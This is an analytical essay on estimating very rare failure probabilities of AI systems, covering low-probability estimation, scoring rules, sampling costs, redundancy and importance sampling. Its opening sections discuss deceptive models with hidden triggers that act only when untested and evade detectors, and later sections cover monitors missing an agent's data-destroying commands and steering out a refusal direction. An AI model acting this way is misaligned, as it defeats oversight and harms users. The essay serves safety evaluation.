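The Alignment Research Center argues that very rough estimates could reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well during training and testing so that it can cause harm later. Such a model tries to act only when it believes nobody is testing it, but it will sometimes be wrong. Catastrophic actions are also complex, so a benign model has almost no chance of producing one by accident. If both claims are true, the deceptive model has a far higher probability of failure than the benign one, even if both probabilities are much too low to measure by ordinary testing.

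Suppose the probability is 10^-12 for the deceptive model and 10^-30 for the benign one. A cutoff at 10^-21 would separate them even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of almost a billion. Testers wouldn't need a good estimate for the benign model. They would only have to notice that the deceptive model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

The premise about complexity is plausible for a doomsday device, the center's own example, but not for a lost database. Deleting a database can take a single command, as it did at PocketOS. A careless coding agent with no harmful aims might delete data more often than a deceptive agent reveals itself, so the operator could not tell from a high estimate which kind of agent it had.

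The argument also depends on the detector. If the detector recognizes only one harmful output in a thousand, the measured probability for the deceptive model falls from 10^-12 to 10^-15, which is still far above 10^-30. But if the model can identify a harmful action that the detector will never recognize, it can take that action and look benign. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion would give both models a measured probability of about 10^-9, hiding the difference between them. The center acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build a good enough detector.

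Estimation can detect the deceptive model only if the input distribution includes something that could trigger its bad behavior. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write convincing newspaper articles from 2032, but they could randomize the details they don't know, such as the president's name, so that some rare combination might trigger the behavior. The estimator would only need to account for that combination's probability, so nobody would have to find it. Wu and Hilton similarly suggest using a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use.

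Even a very wide input distribution can give almost no probability to some triggers. The essay *Low Probability Estimation* describes Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too large for current computers to factor. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, so testers cannot trigger the behavior with fake ones. The chance that a randomly generated input contains the right factors is below 10^-300. On the testers' inputs, the deceptive model would therefore look safer than a benign model with a 10^-30 probability of catastrophe.

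The Alignment Research Center concedes that widening the inputs will not catch every case. It hopes to build estimators that use whatever the model knows about the inputs it will meet. The essay's author worked at the center for a year and still could not explain what "knowing" means here. The author argues that if it means the probability a scheming model consciously assigns to encountering its trigger, then extracting that number is as hard as getting the model to reveal any other belief it wants to hide.

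Computation is also an obstacle, because accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program produces a given result is at least NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate only has to be good enough to detect deliberate catastrophe, and that the training process that created the behavior must leave information about it. The center later added that if training could scramble a model's weights thoroughly enough, studying the finished network would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, so it plans to follow the structure as training creates it. Its newer estimators outperform sampling on networks with random weights, but those networks have no learned deception to detect.

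### Scoring an estimate

Researchers compare estimators on events whose probabilities they know, usually from running a small model billions of times. To score the estimates, they need a loss function, a formula that turns the difference between an estimate p̂ and the true probability p into a penalty.

Squared error, (p̂-p)^2, has the same weakness as absolute error, because it also rewards guessing zero. If p is 10^-9, the penalty for an estimate of 3 × 10^-9 is four times the penalty for an estimate of zero. More common events also dominate an average over many events. A 10% error on a probability of 10^-5 has a squared error of 10^-12, which is a million times the penalty for estimating zero when the probability is 10^-9.

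The goal in *Competing with sampling* has the same problem. The goal is for an analytic estimator's squared error to be no larger than that of random sampling with the same computing time. If p is 10^-9 and there is time for a million samples, sampling has a typical error of about 3 × 10^-8, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 10^-9. Meeting the goal would therefore not by itself make an estimator useful for rare events, though the center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones.

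Squared error on a logarithmic scale, (log p̂ - log p)^2, fixes this by treating a factor of ten the same way at every probability. However, it is not a proper scoring rule, which would give the best expected score to someone who reports the average of their beliefs about p. If p is equally likely to be 10^-11, 10^-9 or 10^-7, an estimate of 10^-9 gets the best expected logarithmic score, but the release rule needs the average, 3.4 × 10^-8. An estimator tuned for logarithmic error can therefore make a system look much safer than the operator should assume.

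Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is a proper scoring rule and also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

p/p̂ - ln(p/p̂) - 1.

This loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. When the estimate is off by a factor of 1,000, the penalties are 5.9 and 992, respectively.

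Like logarithmic error, the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. The constant b keeps the adjusted estimate above zero. Parulekar and Liu object that choosing these constants requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The adjusted scores could overstate how useful a method would be to an operator who has only its raw estimates.

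Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, leaves the estimates alone and changes the penalty. For one event it is

B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t-p)(t+ε)^(-α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability p at every value between p and p̂, with more weight on smaller values. The small constant ε keeps the result finite when p̂ is zero. To combine many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by p^(α-2-γ) and take the average. When γ is zero, a given relative error counts about equally at every probability, and a larger γ gives extra weight to the rarest events.

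The parameter α controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε and γ at zero, the formula gives these penalties for errors of a factor of ten:

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.405 | Half the squared error, divided by p^2 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Equal penalties |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | Itakura–Saito loss |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | Underestimates 100 times worse |

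The release rule offers a way to choose α. Suppose the target is 10^-9. If an operator releases a system whose true probability is 10^-8, the expected harm is ten times the benefit, for a net loss of 9B. If the operator instead holds back a system at 10^-10, the net loss is 0.9B. The loss from the wrong release is ten times as large, which corresponds to an α of a little over 2.2. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety, but 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At 6, an estimate ten times too low counts about 350,000 times as much as one ten times too high. That is hard to justify from expected harm alone, though someone might accept it for a catastrophe with no possibility of recovery.

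### How the ranking of estimators reverses

The choice of α can change which estimator looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS and QLD with two importance sampling methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which has three small language models and eight input distributions. Each method estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. These probabilities were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The table gives average losses for the two leading methods, and lower is better.

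| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, although the average losses for the two-layer model are nearly equal. With α at 2, QLD has the lower loss in all 24. The importance sampling methods do worse on average in every case, because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. Their exact scores are not very informative, because the penalty for a zero depends heavily on the choice of ε.

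The reversal happens because GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low, while QLD tends to be too high. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 cuts the penalty for an estimate a thousand times too high from 59 to 6, and raises the penalty for one a thousand times too low from 59 to 992. A few large underestimates can then make up most of the average loss. For the two-layer model, a single input distribution accounts for about nine-tenths of each method's loss at α = 2.

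GA-AMLS's lead under equal penalties is less secure. The "true" probabilities come from about 4.3 billion runs, so an event with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times, and its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events that appeared least often, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently. GA-AMLS still did better in all three models on events seen between 50 and 200 times, but QLD did better in the two larger models on events seen at least 2,000 times.

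An operator certifying the coding agent would have reason to prefer QLD's errors, because an overestimate leads at worst to an unnecessary delay. Multiplying the GA-AMLS estimates by a safety factor of ten would correct small underestimates, but not the worst ones. In a check on the hardest input distribution, one of twelve GA-AMLS estimates was at least a thousand times too low.

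## What random sampling costs

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is random sampling. Testers run the unmodified system on n inputs drawn from the distribution it will meet in use, count the failures, k, and take k/n as the estimate. They don't need to know how the system works, and the estimate is right on average. The drawback is that the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability.

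### How many trials it takes

If the trials are independent, the estimate k/n has a standard error of sqrt(p(1-p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, r:

r = sqrt((1-p)/(np)).

For rare events 1-p is almost exactly 1, so the number of trials needed for a relative standard error of r is

n ≈ 1/(p r²).

The relative error depends only on np, the number of failures the testers can expect to see. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, and reducing it to 5% takes about 400.

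Rougher estimates need far fewer samples. With three expected failures, the estimate will be within a factor of ten of the truth about 95% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur when the testers see no failures, which has a probability of e^-3, or 5%. With ten expected failures, the estimate will be within a factor of two about 97% of the time.

When the testers see no failures, they can still calculate an upper confidence bound. A system with failure probability p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1-p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

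p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below a target p*, testers need about 3/p* trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to -3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| p | Bound at p with no failures, or an estimate within a factor of ten | Estimate within a factor of two | 10% relative standard error |
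|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |

The coding agent's operator, with a target of 10^-9, needs 3 billion actions without a loss. Assuming each action costs one cent to run and check, the test would cost $30 million. Measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% would cost $1 billion.

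Three billion actions is also three times what the agent's customers run in a year. If every failure is a catastrophe, an operator who tolerates F failures a year over N actions has a target of F/N per action, and the test needs 3N/F trials. An operator who tolerates one failure a year must therefore test three years' worth of use, however heavy the use is. An operator who accepts only a 1% chance of any loss in a year has a target of 10^-11 and must test 300 years' worth, which costs $3 billion.

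An agent that meets the target can still fail such a test. An agent with a failure probability of exactly 10^-9 would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3 billion actions without a loss. At 10^-10 it would have a 74% chance of passing, and at 10^-11 a 97% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either an agent much safer than the target requires or a longer test that allows for a few failures.

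### What one failure changes

Each failure raises the upper bound and so lengthens the test.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Actions needed for a bound of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 billion |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 billion |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 billion |

If the agent destroys one database in 3 billion actions, the bound rises from 10^-9 to 1.6 × 10^-9 and the agent misses its target. The operator might then pay $17 million for another 1.7 billion actions, hoping to finish with one failure in 4.7 billion. But extending the test only after a bad result gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 10^-9 would now pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension would raise that figure.

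The developer might prefer to fix whatever caused the loss. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Retraining a language model to prevent one failure carries the same risk, because it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. It is therefore more cautious to start counting again from zero after retraining.

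Comparing two models also takes many trials. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of the agent deletes data less often than the old one. The usual test allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, in either direction, and has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. Each version then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 + p2) / (p1 - p2)²

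trials. To tell 10^-6 from 2 × 10^-6, that comes to about 24 million actions for each version, or roughly $470,000 for the pair. To tell 10^-9 from 2 × 10^-9, it comes to 24 billion each and $470 million. Large differences are much easier to detect: telling 10^-6 from 10^-5 takes only about a million actions each.

### Stopping a test early

Testers can look at results as they arrive if they set the stopping rule in advance. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, they choose one failure probability that would be acceptable and one that would not. After each trial, they calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be under the unacceptable probability than under the acceptable one. They reject the system if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accept it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise continue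 testing.

For the coding agent, suppose 10^-10 is acceptable, 10^-9 is not, and the operator wants at most about a 5% chance of either mistake. The limits are 19 and 1/19. Each deletion multiplies the ratio by ten, and each harmless action reduces it very slightly. The operator would accept the agent after 3.3 billion actions without a deletion, and each deletion would raise the required number of actions by 2.6 billion. The operator would reject the agent after two deletions in the first 1.8 billion actions, or three in the first 4.4 billion.

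A fixed-length test with similar error rates needs 6.3 billion actions and allows two deletions. The sequential test would need about 4.2 billion on average for an agent whose probability of a deletion is 10^-10 per action, and about 2.5 billion for one at 10^-9. The saving is far greater for a dangerous agent at 10^-7, which would make its second deletion after about 20 million actions on average, so the operator would spend only $200,000 before rejecting it. Accepting a safe agent remains expensive, because even a perfect one has to complete 3.3 billion actions.

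### What reliability engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight system required to have at most a 10^-9 probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

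Some developers hoped to do better with reliability growth models. They fix each bug as it appears, record how long the program runs between failures, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied a simple model of this kind to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

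Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down in this way because developers tend to find and remove the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In another, from a command and control system, testers had by the 40th failure run the program for 22 times its then-current estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th for 70 times. Each new level of reliability therefore took proportionally more testing than the last.

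Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices: relax the requirement or give up trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Regulators did some of each. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never allowed assessors to assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. Aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour excluded software faults, and the industry's guidance on software set no numerical requirement for them because no available method gave trustworthy results at that level. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognizes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

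### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are a useful test of this pessimism because companies have since driven them many miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this.

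| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 20% in the second row is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, so the relative standard error is about 10%. An estimate that precise requires observing about 100 deaths, which matches the formula. The third row assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take 215 billion miles if the cars were only 5% safer.

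By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, or about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

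These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock, because serious crashes are roughly 20 times as common as deaths and a large difference takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. With data through March 2026, Waymo still had not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone, so it did not publish one. Driving 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

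The mileage did grow much faster than some observers expected. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman calculated that Waymo, then giving 50,000 rides a week, would need about 20 years to drive the 300 million miles without a death needed to show that it was no worse than an average human driver. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, it drove 51 million miles. At that pace, it would cover 300 million miles in about a year and a half. But nearly all of this evidence came after release, from cars carrying paying passengers, so it could not have been used to decide whether to release them.

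Koopman also points out that the calculation assumes software updates never add a defect. Waymo mostly combines the miles driven by all versions of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few miles for each. An AI developer who combined results from successive models would be making the same assumption, and would need some reason to think each new model was at least as safe as the earlier ones.

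### What a clean record predicts

An operator may care less about a confidence bound than about whether the next year will pass without a loss. Answering that takes Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about p held before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n trials without a failure, the probability of m more without one is then

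(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is barely more than one half, so a long clean record gives only about an even chance of another equally long one. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for software that runs continuously. They concluded that an observer without prior evidence would have to see it run for 10^9 hours without a failure to have even odds of another 10^9 failure-free hours.

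If the coding agent completes 3 billion actions without destroying anybody's data, it has a 75% chance of avoiding a loss over the next year and a 50% chance of avoiding one over the next three. An operator could instead release it gradually, doubling the total number of actions whenever a stage passes without a loss. This would limit the damage from a very dangerous agent, but each new stage would still have about an even chance of causing a loss, no matter how many stages had already passed.

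A uniform prior is very pessimistic, since it gives the agent only a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting its target before any testing. Most developers would have reason to expect better, but they would have to expect much better for a short test to support a strong conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who runs a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting another million hours. In their example, the observer must have believed before the test that the chance of lasting a million hours was already 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

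### Using evidence from outside the test

Developers could justify a stronger prior with their record on earlier products. If a company has used the same method n times and every product has met its target, Littlewood and Strigini, again starting from a uniform prior, put the chance that the next product will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of missing it is still 1 in 12. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have met their targets. For a target of 10^-9, confirming this would take billions of trials of each product.

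Experts may be willing to state one belief about p without being able to describe a whole prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for that one belief, then assumes the least favorable prior that is consistent with it. Suppose experts are confident, with probability θ, that the agent's failure probability is no higher than some low value ε. They say nothing about the remaining possibilities. The least favorable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above the target, where the agent would be unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n trials without a failure, the operator can then be confident that the agent meets its target with a probability of at least

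θe^(-nε) / (θe^(-nε) + (1-θ)e^(-np*)).

If the experts are 90% sure that p is at most 10^-10, this reaches 95% confidence after 830 million actions without a loss, instead of 3 billion. If they are only 50% sure, it takes 3.3 billion, slightly more than the rule of three requires. For the experts who start at 90%, a test of one million actions would raise confidence to just 90.01%.

The method prevents experts from gaining confidence through convenient assumptions about parts of the prior they never considered, but it doesn't check the belief they start with. An operator who relies on that initial 90% saves about $22 million of testing, but if the experts were overconfident, the result will be too. Checking the claim directly would require more trials than the operator was trying to avoid.

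### Multiplying the reliability of redundant systems

Engineers often reach very low failure probabilities by combining several less reliable components. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program vote on each output, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about

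3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12

per run. At one run a second, that is about 10^-8 per hour. Testers could support the figure of 10^-6 for each version with only a few million trials.

Unless the versions are known to fail independently, the same measurements are consistent with a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour. Testers could measure how often the versions fail together, but joint failures must be as rare as the system's target failure rate, so this takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, yet testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failures.

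In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, using versions unreliable enough for joint failures to appear. As Butler and Finelli recount, they ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers debated the experiment's credibility, though later experiments supported its conclusion. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that using several different versions brings some gain over using a single one.

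Versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let h(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of h(x)², which equals the square of the average of h(x) plus its variance. If failures were independent, the chance would be just the square of the average, so the two figures match only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each version then fails with probability 10^-4. The probability that both fail is 10^-5, a thousand times higher than the 10^-8 that independence would give.

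The same multiplication can understate the risk when a second model checks each of the coding agent's commands. If the agent tries to destroy data once in 100,000 actions, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 destructive commands in a separate test, the product is 10^-9. But the agent may make most of its mistakes in confusing situations, such as when somebody has labeled a live database as a test copy, and the same label could mislead the monitor. If the monitor misses one in 100 of the deletions that the agent actually attempts, the failure probability is 10^-7, and customers lose 100 databases a year. The risk is even greater if the monitor is another copy of the same model.

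### Cheap, parallel trials

AI developers could reply to the engineers' pessimism that they can copy a model as many times as their hardware allows and run all the copies at once. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, a single copy would need about 950 years to complete 3 billion actions, while ten thousand copies would need 35 days. Ten thousand copies would accumulate running time 1,000 times as fast as Butler and Finelli's ten flight computers and 100 times as fast as Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars. A million copies would increase both multiples by another factor of 100.

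Testers can also save time by running a system faster than it runs in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that this makes little difference for flight control, where the computer handles ten inputs a second and has no idle time to skip. But if a system received one input a day and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Coding agents may be in between, since testers can skip the hours an agent spends waiting for a person to reply.

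Neither method reduces the number of trials, so neither lowers the cost of testing when the price is set per action. With a budget of B dollars and a price of d dollars per action, the lowest target that a test with no failures can support is 3d/B. At one cent per action, $30,000 is enough for 10^-6 and $3 million for 10^-8. Each tenfold fall in price lowers the target tenfold. Wu and Hilton's benchmark shows that billions of trials are already practical for small enough models, but each of its runs only had to produce a single token.

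Agents cost more to test because every action needs a realistic environment and a way to check the result. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether a program's output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. Software can automatically check whether a database still exists and has a working backup. But if a person had to review each action for $1, the coding agent's test would cost $3 billion.

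Copies of an agent are also much easier to produce than different situations to put them in. At 50 actions per task, 3 billion actions make 60 million task runs. Suppose the operator has only 60,000 realistic tasks and runs each one 1,000 times. If the task alone determines whether a deletion occurs, the repeated runs add no information, and the test shows only that fewer than about 1 in 20,000 tasks are dangerous. If each dangerous task involves one deletion, the bound is 10^-6 per action, a thousand times higher than the 10^-9 that 3 billion independent actions would give.

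With enough varied tasks and $30 million, the operator could therefore test the coding agent by random sampling. Stricter targets are still far too expensive to test this way. The agent that must not escape its developer has a target of 10^-14, so its test would take 3 × 10^14 actions and cost $3 trillion at one cent per action. The price per action would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to bring the total down to $30 million.

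## Importance sampling

Random sampling requires many trials because nearly all of them end harmlessly and add almost nothing to the estimate. In importance sampling, testers run an altered version of the system, called the proposal, that fails often. They then count each failure as a small fraction of one to correct for how much more likely the alteration made it.

### How the reweighting works

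Let P(y) be the probability that the original system produces an output y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. The weight of the output is

w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

If the proposal makes a particular failure a million times likelier, that failure has a weight of one in a million. Testers draw n outputs from the proposal, run the detector C on each, and add up the weights of the failures:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(y_i) C(y_i).

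Over many repeated tests, this estimate averages out to the true failure probability, because Q cancels:

Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × C(y) = Σ P(y) C(y) = p.

The cancellation works only if the proposal has some chance of producing every failure the original system can produce. Testers also need to know P(y) and Q(y). These are easy to calculate for a language model, because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, even if a different model wrote the text. But testers need access to the token probabilities and usually to the model's internals, which outside auditors may not have.

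The estimate is right on average even for a terrible proposal. A bad choice shows up in the variance:

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × (Σ P(y)² C(y)/Q(y) - p²).

A failure contributes a great deal to this sum if Q(y) is much smaller than P(y). Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts, and their formula gives the number of samples needed for a relative standard error of r:

n ≈ (1/r²) × ((1 + χ²)/h - 1).

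Here h is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and χ² is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average weight. A good proposal therefore fails often and gives all its failures similar weights. If testers use the original system as the proposal, every weight is 1, χ² is zero and h equals p, so the formula reduces to the one for random sampling.

The quantity (1 + χ²)/h measures how far the actual proposal is from the best possible one. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives necessary and sufficient sample sizes from a quantity of this kind. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives examples in which a smaller sample very probably produces a large error.

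The best possible proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original system:

Q*(y) = P(y) C(y)/p.

Every weight is then exactly p, so a single sample gives the answer with no error. But the formula contains p, which the testers are trying to find. Generating outputs from Q* one token at a time also requires p, because at each step the testers would need the probability that the text so far will end in a failure, and before the first token that probability is p. Calculating it exactly means adding up every possible continuation. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Yang and colleagues count about 10^47 possible outputs of only ten tokens.

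### A worked example

Suppose a model writes nine tokens, each of which has a 0.1 chance of being type A, regardless of the tokens before it. The probability p that all nine are type A is 0.1^9, or 10^-9. Random sampling would need 10^11 outputs to estimate p with a relative standard error of 10%.

If the testers raise the chance of A to 0.8 at every token, the proposal produces nine As in 0.8^9, or 13.4%, of its outputs. Each of these outputs has a weight of (0.1/0.8)^9, or 7.45 × 10^-9. Because all the failures have the same weight, χ² is zero and the test requires about 645 samples.

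| Chance of A at each token | Outputs that are all A | Samples for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (original model) | 1 in a billion | 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 51,100 |
| 0.8 | 13.4% | 645 |
| 0.9 | 38.7% | 158 |
| 1 (ideal proposal) | 100% | 1 |

The proposal reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about two million even at 0.5, which is not close to ideal.

Now suppose the harmful event can also happen another way. Each token has a 0.1 chance of being of type B, and an output of nine Bs is just as harmful as one of nine As. This raises the true failure probability to 2 × 10^-9. The testers don't know about the Bs, and when they raised the chance of A, they unintentionally lowered the chance of B to 0.01.

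In 645 samples, they will see about 87 outputs that are all A and almost certainly none that are all B, because the proposal produces nine Bs only once in 10^18 outputs. Their estimate will be close to 10^-9, half the true value. The standard error they calculate from the sample will be about 10^-10, so the true value will be about ten standard errors above their estimate.

The estimate is still unbiased, but only because of outcomes that nobody will ever sample. An output of nine Bs would have a weight of a billion, and if one appeared among the 645 samples, the estimate would be about 1.5 million, although a probability cannot exceed 1. With the Bs included, the proposal needs 2.5 × 10^19 samples for a relative standard error of 10%, which is 500 million times as many as random sampling needs.

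The error is only a factor of two because the two kinds of failure are equally common. If the original chance of B were 0.2 at each token, all-B outputs would have a probability of 5 × 10^-7, and the testers would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500.

A coding agent can also destroy data in several ways. It might run an explicit command to delete a database, restore an old backup over a live database, or run a cleanup script in the wrong folder. A proposal that makes delete commands common may leave the other two actions as rare as before, or make them rarer because the probabilities of all the agent's possible actions must add up to one.

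### Effective sample size

Testers often judge a proposal by its effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

*Estimation of cosmological parameters using adaptive importance sampling* (2009) notes that the effective sample size lies between 1 and the number of samples. If 87 failures have equal weights, the effective sample size is 87. If one failure has a thousand times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size drops to about 1.2, because that single output determines nearly the whole estimate.

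A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't show that the proposal covers every kind of failure, because the formula includes only the sampled outputs. In the example, the testers see 87 all-A outputs with identical weights, so their effective sample size is as high as possible. The true ratio of effective to actual failures, which includes the all-B outputs, is about 3 × 10^-17. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their method, which uses the effective sample size during training only as rough feedback.

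The estimated variance has the same weakness. Some testers stop sampling once it falls below a chosen tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this rule is very likely to stop the test by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are, so even a very bad proposal will probably pass. They doubt that any check based on an importance sampling estimate itself will work.

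### Why long outputs are harder

The weight of an output is a product with one factor for each token:

w(y) = Π P(token | text so far) / Q(token | text so far).

Small discrepancies therefore multiply. Suppose that, among failures, the ratio of each token's ideal probability to its actual probability under the proposal typically differs from 1 by 10%, independently of the other tokens. Then 1 + χ² is 1.01 raised to the power of the number of tokens. The table shows how many times more samples this proposal needs than one that fails equally often but has equal weights, for a ten-token reply, one of the coding agent's 200-token actions, and a whole task of 50 actions.

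| Typical discrepancy per token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 8,100 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 × 10^43 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 31 million | 2 × 10^374 |

A proposal that works well for one action may be useless for a whole task. Testers can reduce this problem by changing the model at only a few points, since any token that is equally likely under both models contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. For the coding agent, they might change the model only for the action in which it chooses a command. The sandbox's replies don't change the weight either, provided the sandbox responds the same way to both versions of the agent.

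### Steering a model toward harm

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering, which means changing a network's internal activations while it runs. They take the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. This gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Removing more of it produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the ones the original model would give, so their importance weights vary more.

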